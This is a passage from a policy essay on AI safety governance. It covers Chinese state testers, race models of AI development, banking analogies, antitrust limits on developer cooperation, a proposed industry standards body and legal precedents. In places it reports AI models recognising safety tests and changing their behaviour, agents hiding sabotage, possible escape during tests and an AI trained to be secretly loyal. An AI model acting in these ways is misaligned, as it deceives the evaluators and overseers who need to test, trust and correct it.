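State-linked testers also shape the standards that private firms must apply. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, whose priorities include agents and guardrails. According to AI Safety in China, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group, and its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a government security-testing centre. Private firms may contribute to the drafts, but none holds a leading post.

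### Independence from whom?

State testers aren't necessarily lenient with companies. In July 2025 CAICT, one such tester, published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. A tester that wanted only to promote Chinese AI is unlikely to have put 11 of the 15 in the two worst categories.

But CAICT anonymises most of its results. A hospital can't use anonymous results to choose between DeepSeek and Qwen, and developers have less to fear from them. CAICT and Ant Group, an affiliate of DeepSeek's competitor Alibaba, also jointly tested one DeepSeek model and found sensitive material in 6 percent of its reasoning processes. The finding may well be right, but readers would trust it more if a competitor's affiliate had not helped produce it.

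Shanghai AI Laboratory has more conflicts of interest. Graylin and colleagues describe it as a developer, a government-supported institution, a commercial operation and a potential evaluator of competing models. They found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other developers' unreleased models, or that its findings affect whether a product is approved. It may therefore depend on developers' permission for access, much as Apollo depends on OpenAI's.

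The state also has more than one interest. It approves AI services, runs tests and writes standards, and according to Graylin and colleagues, it now owns part of DeepSeek. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain companies and scientists. A private evaluator might freely report that a chatbot leaks personal data, but it would take a much greater risk by publishing that the censorship required for registration had made a model less honest.

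State priorities also affect what gets tested. A CAICT report from November 2025 accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark three months later, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. A private firm could test for the others, but someone would have to pay for work that registration doesn't require.

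Chinese evaluators have one advantage over American ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and study their internal workings without asking the developer. An evaluator in London or Singapore can then publish its findings without fear of the Chinese regulator.

Neo Research is one of the few independent labs that systematically test Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. It found that the models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. This is a problem for a registration system built on banks of prepared questions, because a model could answer them all acceptably and still behave differently with the public.

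China introduced new AI export controls in 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open models. Even if the releases continue, an evaluator cannot learn from downloaded weights how a company uses its unreleased models or whether its staff ignored a warning during training. A Chinese evaluator needs the developer's permission or an order from the state to find that out.

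## Does having fewer AI developers make safety easier to oversee?

A regulator could watch three developers more closely than twelve, and in most models of a race to build advanced AI, fewer competitors mean less risk. But a fault in a dominant developer's model would reach more people, and a regulator would find that developer harder to confront. Economists have debated the same question about banks for decades without settling it. Even if having fewer developers would be safer, it doesn't follow that developers should own the companies that test them.

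### The case for fewer developers

Suppose a government employs 60 people who can examine frontier models. If there are three developers, it can assign 20 people to each, which may be enough to follow a training run from start to finish. If there are 12, it can assign only five to each, and they would spend most of their time reading documents the developers had prepared.

Fewer developers would also duplicate less safety work. Designing a system that watches a company's AI agents for misbehaviour costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one. If the design costs $100 million and the industry spends $1.2 billion a year on safety, 12 developers with equal budgets would each spend their whole safety budget on it. Three developers with equal budgets would each have $300 million left for other safety work.

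A pause in training would also be easier to arrange with fewer developers, because it works only if each developer believes the others are keeping to it. Three developers form three pairs of rivals who must trust each other, while 12 form 66.

Each additional developer also adds a chance that something will go wrong. If every developer had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 14 percent with three developers and 46 percent with 12. The real chances aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and may all make the same mistake, so having fewer developers would help less than this calculation implies.

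### A model of the race

Researchers have studied one part of the case, the pressure to cut corners, in some detail. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model randomly assigns each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

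A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

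Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and those wins are now riskier by d. It stops cutting when the gain, d × s × e/µ, equals the cost, d/n. Solving for s gives

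s = µ/(e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

When e = 1 and µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. With two teams, each team's safety level, s, is 0.5. A team that cut s by 0.01 would gain 0.005 from winning more often and lose 0.005 from riskier wins, so it has no reason to change. With five teams, the same cut from s = 0.5 still gains 0.005, but each team wins only one time in five, so the loss falls to 0.002. The teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

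Hostility matters as much as the number of teams, because the formula multiplies the two. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 percent. A merger could therefore increase the risk if it made teams more hostile. Suppose three of those five teams are American and two are Chinese. Merging the American teams would leave three teams and cut the risk to 33 percent if nothing else changed. But if the merger alarmed the Chinese teams and pushed hostility above 0.83, the risk would be higher than before.

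Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger. The table shows the results of their formulas for the example with e = 1 and µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader has to go fast enough to discourage the runner-up, so the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3.

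This result raises a concern about outside evaluators, who often publish what an AI system can do. A report that two developers have almost equal capabilities might encourage both to hurry. But the result covers only information about capability. A report that the leading developer had dropped a precaution could help regulators and customers put pressure on it, and the model behind the result includes neither group.

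Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The danger in the model comes mainly from the assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything and that every precaution slows a team down. But some precautions don't, such as catching an AI system cheating during training, which makes the product better as well as safer. And if customers can switch to a system released later, finishing second is much less of a loss.

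### Later models and an experiment

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a rival's catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

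Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Dziuda suggested that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones, so that they would have the resources for both safety and progress. But in the model, adding a developer can also help if it is a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to slow down.

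Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified a similar race, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition so that the three labs would spend half their computing power on research. Going from three labs to two in Gan's model also differs from a merger, because it removes the third lab's computing power. A merged company would keep that computing power and might go faster.

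The model is more useful for comparing policies. A limit on research that bound all three labs would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. A single lab would choose the same pace under Gan's formula, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear the full risk to its own business. So a monopoly is safer in this model because it ends the race, and a rule that rivals followed would achieve the same without a merger.

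Devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk less while the race continues. If every lab raised the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk with three labs would fall to about 54 percent, almost the same as with two labs at 5 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by moving more computing power from customers to research.

A monopolist might still release a dangerous product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a single developer that can either release a system immediately or test it first. The developer's incentives match society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit.

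Suppose a system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, in which case the developer earns 10 and its customers gain 20. If the system is unsafe, society loses 100, but the developer pays only 10. The developer expects to gain 4 (7 minus 3) from releasing it, while society expects to lose 9 (21 minus 30). The developer receives a third of the benefit, so if it had to pay for a third of the harm, it would expect to lose 3 and would not release the system. Making developers liable for more of the harm can therefore prevent such a release, while removing their competitors would not.

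Competition can also lead developers to release too early. When Choi and colleagues introduced a second developer, both sometimes did so to avoid losing customers to whichever released first. This was more likely when their technologies were similar. If testing was imprecise, each developer might instead wait to see how the other's system worked in public.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment is weak evidence about real developers, because company managers answer to boards and courts and the participants did not. But it suggests that a market with only two developers could still be dangerous if one of them were losing.

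### A single point of failure

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a few dominant AI systems could become single points of failure. If many banks or hospitals relied on the same system, one fault could disrupt all of them at once.

Suppose 100 hospitals use one AI model to decide which patients need urgent care, and the model has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious fault. All 100 hospitals would fail together about once a century. If ten unrelated models with the same reliability served ten hospitals each, serious faults would happen ten times as often, but each would affect only ten hospitals. The average number of hospital failures would be the same, but with ten models the other 90 hospitals could usually take the patients.

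Several developers provide this protection only if their systems fail in different ways. Choi and colleagues note that most AI products are adapted from a few underlying models and may inherit the same flaws. If ten chatbots are built on one company's model, a single fault in that model could affect all of them.

A dominant developer is also harder to discipline. A regulator that finds a serious flaw in a model used by a tenth of hospitals can order the developer to withdraw it until the flaw is fixed. If nearly every hospital depends on the model, withdrawing it may harm more patients than the flaw would. The developer knows this and can resist the regulator or delay complying.

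Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it supervises, could happen without bribery. A regulator with one company to supervise would get most of its technical knowledge from that company and recruit many of its staff there. It also couldn't check the company's claims against what other developers manage to do. If the company said that it couldn't detect hidden sabotage by its AI agents, the regulator would have to accept this or investigate for itself.

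British law already recognises the value of such comparisons in the water industry. The regulator Ofwat judges each regional water monopoly in England and Wales partly by comparing it with the others. When two large companies want to merge, the competition authority must consider whether losing one would make Ofwat's comparisons worse. AI regulators could use the same argument against a merger of two developers, even if the developers served different customers.

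*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which Western governments bring all work on AGI into one project. Forethought expected this to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain them and teams inside the project could still race each other. It was unsure how this would affect racing with China, which might respond by speeding up its own work.

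The effect on security was unclear too. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect them, but it would also attract more determined thieves.

Forethought worried mainly that a single project would have too much power. Without competitors, it would control far more resources and have less reason to share its best systems with the public. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to a few people. A government could build checks and balances into the project, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Forethought concluded that centralisation was "probably net bad" but stressed that it was very uncertain.

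That conclusion applies less to a market that shrinks from six developers to three, because three companies can still expose each other's failures and offer customers a choice. Most of the danger Forethought describes would therefore come with the last few mergers.

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought points out that rival developers may examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. They may also build safer products, provided customers want them and can recognise them. The Civitas Institute, a think tank that favours competition among frontier developers, likewise argues that customers must understand the risks of the products they choose. It thinks customers' understanding is improving as outside researchers share findings and laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to disclose safety information. If that's right, competition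 on safety depends partly on independent evaluators.

### Evidence from banking

Governments have faced a similar choice in banking for much longer. They have to decide whether they would rather supervise a few large banks or many small ones, and a bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it.

Many economists have argued that competition makes banks riskier. A bank in a crowded market must pay savers more and earns less from its loans, so its owners have less future profit to lose if a gamble bankrupts it.

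*Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) used data on 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that systemic banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, even after controlling for differences in economic conditions and regulation. This is probably the best evidence for consolidation from any industry.

But the same study found more crises in countries whose rules restricted competition, for example by making it harder to open a bank. A market can have only a few large firms and still be competitive if newcomers can enter. For AI, the finding would support tolerating a few developers that have outgrown their rivals, but not licensing rules that keep new ones out.

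Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed earlier evidence and called it "mixed". They also showed that concentration can make banks riskier, because a bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and higher interest payments can push borrowers towards riskier projects.

In an invented example, a shopkeeper borrows $100 for one of two projects. The safe project returns $120 for certain, and the risky one returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the project returns nothing, the shopkeeper defaults and owes nothing more. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves a profit of $15 and the risky one an average of $12.50, so the shopkeeper chooses the safe one. At 12 percent, the safe project leaves $8 and the risky one an average of $9. The shopkeeper then chooses the risky project, so charging a higher rate has made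 the bank's loan riskier.

Something similar could happen with AI if a dominant developer charged high prices for a well-supervised model. Some businesses would then run a cheaper model with no guardrails, and the risk would move from the developer to its former customers.

Later research has not settled the matter. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection overall between competition and stability. The results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability, and on their data and methods.

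Evidence from individual countries is also mixed. A few large banks dominate Canadian banking, and none of them failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Iceland's banking system was also highly concentrated, and its three largest banks collapsed within a week in October 2008. Since both countries had only a few large banks, something else must explain the difference, such as how fast the banks grew or how well the government supervised them.

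Banks are also easier to supervise than AI developers in some ways. Supervisors can demand a bank's records, compare its capital with a standard minimum and study decades of past failures. AI regulators have no agreed measure of how close a developer is to disaster and no comparable record of failures. They would therefore depend more on skilled examiners, however many developers there were.

### Evaluators are a separate market

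The case for fewer developers doesn't apply to evaluators. In the race models, an extra developer is dangerous because it may skip precautions to finish first, but evaluators don't build competing AI models. If three frontier developers merged into one, ten independent evaluators could still examine it, just as many accounting firms can compete to audit a country's only railway.

The practical arguments for having fewer developers don't support letting developers own evaluators either. When a developer buys an evaluator, regulators have just as many places to inspect and lose an organisation that could have helped them. The purchase may add to the developer's safety staff, but not to the industry's total. A pause would also be harder to verify, because rivals would have little reason to trust a report from a competitor's subsidiary.

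Security is a better argument for having fewer evaluators. Each outside organisation with access to an unreleased model increases the risk that someone will steal it or let it escape during a test. But having evaluators work inside the developer reduces that risk without the developer buying them, and regulators could limit the most sensitive access to a small number of approved evaluators.

When the work is helping engineers fix a model, the better access that the invented evaluator Larkfield gained from its owner may justify its loss of independence. But a government that had accepted a single developer on safety grounds would need an outside opinion more than it did before the merger, because it would no longer have a second developer to compare with the first.

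### Fewer customers

Mergers between developers could still weaken evaluators that remain independent. Suppose six developers each pay for four outside assessments a year at $500,000 apiece, so evaluators earn $12 million a year. If the developers then merge into two companies that each pay for six assessments a year, the evaluators' income falls to $6 million.

The larger companies might instead buy 12 assessments each, perhaps because they release more models or face more public attention. Evaluators would then earn as much as before, but their position would be weaker because offending one developer could shut them out of half their market, rather than a sixth as when there were six developers.

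Consolidation could also reduce the number of promises to use outside evaluators. Under the White House accord of September 2026, as Gan describes it, six AI and chip companies each promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check their controls. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. A merger between two of the companies would leave five promises, and if the merged company later withdrew, evaluators would lose a larger share of their work than if one of the original companies had.

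Companies that sell guardrails to ordinary businesses would lose less, because a bank still needs to filter its chatbot's answers even if there are only two models available. But a guardrail that works with every developer's model would be worth less if there were fewer models, and a dominant developer could more easily include its own guardrail with its model.

Evaluators of frontier models have no such second group of buyers, and most of Apollo Research's published assessments already concern one developer, OpenAI. A government that approved a merger of developers to supervise them better could therefore weaken the outside evaluators it would need for that supervision, unless the evaluators had income from outside the developers.

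## Can rivals cooperate on safety without shutting smaller firms out?

Rivals can cooperate on safety in most ways without shutting smaller firms out. Competition law already lets them share warnings about attacks, do joint research and write open standards. Agreements to release less or later face much closer scrutiny under competition law, and the heads of several AI companies seemed to propose roughly that in September 2026. For a small safety venture, the standards are probably the bigger danger, because a body controlled by the largest developers could decide which tests count and who may carry them out.

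### What the law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including those that fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. European law exempts some agreements that improve products or technology, provided customers get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition remains. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to restrict new technology, but makes exceptions for purposes such as joint research and common standards.

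*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could work together on safety. The table gives the main ones, with a rough estimate of the legal risk in the United States.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Possible effect on small safety ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and attack methods | Low, if companies leave out prices and launch plans | Their tools fall behind if they can't see the data |
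| Joint research and shared computing | Low to moderate | Helpful if they can take part |
| Open safety standards | Low, if the process is fair | New business, but also new costs |
| Testing each other's models | Moderate, because tests can reveal future products | Less demand for outside testers |
| Pausing development at an agreed danger level | High | More time for each test, but fewer models to test |

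Developers could not easily defend an agreement to pause by proving that racing is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar argument in 1978. It had barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should ask Congress for an exemption.

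Sharing information about threats is much safer. Airlines already exchange sensitive safety information, and the Obama administration made clear that companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, which set out the forum's founding criteria, limits membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, so a guardrail start-up can't join. If one member discovers a new way to defeat safeguards, the others can update their built-in filters within days, while an independent filter maker may have to wait for somebody to publish the method. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how much they are missing.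 The forum could stop putting independent filter makers at a disadvantage, without sharing any less, by giving vetted security firms the same warnings.

### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would give AI developers antitrust exemptions to make cooperation on safety easier, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

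In August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the rivalry among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and saw the greater antitrust risks in chips and other inputs, as Casper (2026) reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*.

In mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, through a standards body or narrow antitrust waivers for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He didn't expect to need a waiver.

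Ferguson responded on 15 September, the same day as Lehane's announcement. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would keep newcomers out and protect the companies already in the lead. The administration has called this kind of request "moat-digging". The attorney general, Todd Blanche, declined to prejudge the question.

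Ferguson was right to worry about combining a law that required every new model to pass an approved test with an exemption that let the leading developers agree on which tests to approve. Either measure could be reasonable alone, but together they would let those developers set the conditions under which their competitors may sell.

On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance, and they cite the request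 for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the ruling in the engineers' case they don't need to. But they must prove an agreement, and several executives can favour slower development without having agreed on anything. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, so the call for a waiver was probably lawful in itself.

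The plaintiffs must also prove that the alleged agreement harmed them. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. A court would have to estimate how much better Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, which would be very hard. Still, competitors rarely discuss coordination so openly, and a judge might think the public statements justify examining the companies' internal messages.

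### Exemption, guidance or neither?

Amodei, Banks and Schiff want some form of exemption. The best argument for one is that fear of a lawsuit can prevent even lawful cooperation. A developer that notices its agents hiding sabotage should warn its rivals the same day, but a cautious company lawyer might delay the warning for weeks. Felstead makes a similar point and surveys new legislation and official guidance as remedies.

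The antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) most often favored guidance alone. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Anthropic also asked only for guidance in a 2024 submission to the government.

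Others want neither. Lehane believes existing law is sufficient, and some of the Chamber's experts agree. One of them thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly, because developers had shown that their own incentives wouldn't keep the public safe. Aidan Gomez, who runs the model developer Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". Gomez has a commercial reason to object, since Cohere competes with the companies involved, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as "a ruse".

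An exemption passed by Congress could block private lawsuits, which guidance cannot do. Consumers like those in the Buist case could still sue even if the Justice Department had issued a favourable letter.

Congress has already used a milder approach for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the authorities of a joint research project pay ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit over it, and courts must apply the rule of reason. A similar law covers standards organisations, but not the companies that take part.

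Extending this approach to the sharing of safety information seems better than a broad exemption. It would reduce the fear of lawsuits without making an agreed slowdown legal. The protection should also cover safety ventures, because a law written only for frontier developers would encourage them to talk only to each other.

If Congress wants to permit a coordinated slowdown, it should say so openly and put a public authority in charge. A company that wants to slow down on its own can do so under current law.

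### The planned standards body

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration would converge on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. That plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

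The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

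The three founders would have the most influence over these rules, at least at the start. The working group designing SAFA has discussed well-known outsiders as leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. For the post of scientific adviser, it has considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

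Barnes would bring an evaluator's experience, but as an adviser she would have less power than a voting board member. Barnes's organization, METR, is also one of the best-known evaluators, and a three-person start-up with a new way to detect deception might have different interests. The reports mention no seat for small evaluators.

Small evaluators might get more business if SAFA expects every member to get outside tests before each release. But the working group is still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself, because some members think the government's testing centre lacks the resources to do enough. If it did, SAFA would compete with the evaluators it accredits, putting small evaluators in much the same position as Chinese testing firms that compete with state-linked institutes.

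Accreditation could also be expensive for small firms. If the security checks and paperwork cost $250,000 a year, an evaluator with $5 million in revenue would spend 5 percent of it on accreditation, while an accounting firm with $500 million in revenue from AI work would spend 0.05 percent. Some of this cost is worthwhile, since a careless evaluator could leak an unreleased model. SAFA could limit the cost by basing its fees on revenue and requiring strict security only of evaluators that handle sensitive material.

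Smaller developers might face similar problems. SAFA would define which models need evaluation, and people in the industry worry that this could create a barrier to entry, especially for makers of open models. The working group does not expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round. Those left out would avoid the costs for now, but might later have to meet standards they did not help write.

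The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look more accountable than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA also reserves three board seats for small firms. SAFA would have no government agency to approve its rules or hear appeals. Its enforcement powers are also unclear, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

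The Frontier Model Forum has already shown how large developers might write a shared standard. Its members contributed to a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The method scores what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December 2026.

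A common scale is useful because a developer with limited staff should fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. But the companies whose safeguards fail are helping to decide how serious each failure is. A red-teaming firm could lose customers if its discoveries ranked as minor on the scale. The forum will consider outside comments "in consultation with our members", and outsiders have no vote.

### Developers testing each other

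In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude was more likely to refuse factual questions when it was unsure. The two companies later nearly agreed to further tests, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

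A rival makes a good tester because it has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and tests the other company hasn't seen. It also needs no fee and has an obvious motive to find faults.

That motive weakens if the arrangement continues. A developer might win $20 million in business by publishing a serious fault in its rival's model, but lose $50 million when the rival did the same to it. Both would then prefer to report faults privately. Private reports still help engineers fix models, but customers and regulators don't see them. An outside evaluator has no model for a developer to criticize in return, but the developer could still cut off its access.

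Testing also creates an antitrust problem if it covers unreleased models. Each company could learn what the other will sell next and when, and might adjust its own plans without an explicit agreement. Testing only public models would avoid most of this danger but would find faults too late. The companies could instead use a small team of testers who are barred from discussing what they see with product staff.

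Evaluators could also lose bargaining power. In the earlier example of a negotiation over access, a developer would lose 7 by walking away from evaluators who all insisted on the same minimum terms. If a rival offered the developer a test worth 6, compared with 3 for internal testing, the loss would fall to 4. The developer could then resist an evaluator's demands more easily.

Mutual tests would be most valuable as a supplement to independent assessment. The two developers could let an outside evaluator choose some of the tests, read the full results and publish its own summary. They should not count a rival's test as independent, because each developer depends on the other's goodwill.

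### Three precedents

#### Hydrolevel

A steam boiler can explode if its water falls too low, so a device called a fuel cut-off stops the fuel when the water drops to a certain level. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a new version in the 1960s. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before acting so that it could measure moving water more accurately. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

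The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code that nearly every state had made law. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code on heating boilers. James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter to ASME asking whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply warning that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay.

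ASME sent the answer on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer. By the time it asked for a correction, James was chairman of the subcommittee. ASME eventually stated that the code did not prohibit time delays, but Hydrolevel's sales never recovered.

Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hardin's employer settled, but ASME kept fighting the case, arguing that it had gained nothing from the scheme and had not approved it. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME, six to three. The Court held that a standards organisation is liable when people acting with its apparent authority use its name to harm a competitor. The Court thought liability would give ASME a reason to police its own committees.

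SAFA could be abused in the same way. A developer's employee on a technical committee might issue an informal opinion that a start-up's monitoring tool is unreliable, and salespeople could show it to the start-up's customers the next day. The opinion might even be partly true, just as a delay in a boiler cut-off could in theory be dangerous, which is why customers believed the letter.

#### American carmakers

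In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents without charge, which they presented as cooperation for the public good. According to the complaint, they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates they had all accepted.

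The complaint alleged that the carmakers jointly judged the value of patents that outsiders, including small inventors, offered them, and that if one carmaker got a licence, the others were to receive equally good terms. An inventor therefore couldn't use Ford's interest in a device to get a better price from Chrysler.

Independent companies still ended the delay. The carmakers had allegedly agreed to try to keep exhaust controls off Californian cars until the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved devices from several independent makers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet that deadline.

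The case ended in a settlement in October 1969, without a trial or an admission of guilt, so no court decided whether the conspiracy had existed. The settlement barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from jointly valuing outsiders' patents. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about what was technically possible.

Those restrictions are relevant to AI. If three developers jointly told a regulator that nobody could reliably monitor their agents, the regulator would have trouble finding anyone to contradict them. If a small interpretability firm with a working product were still in business, it could contradict them, as the independent device makers did in California.

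#### European carmakers

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their involvement.

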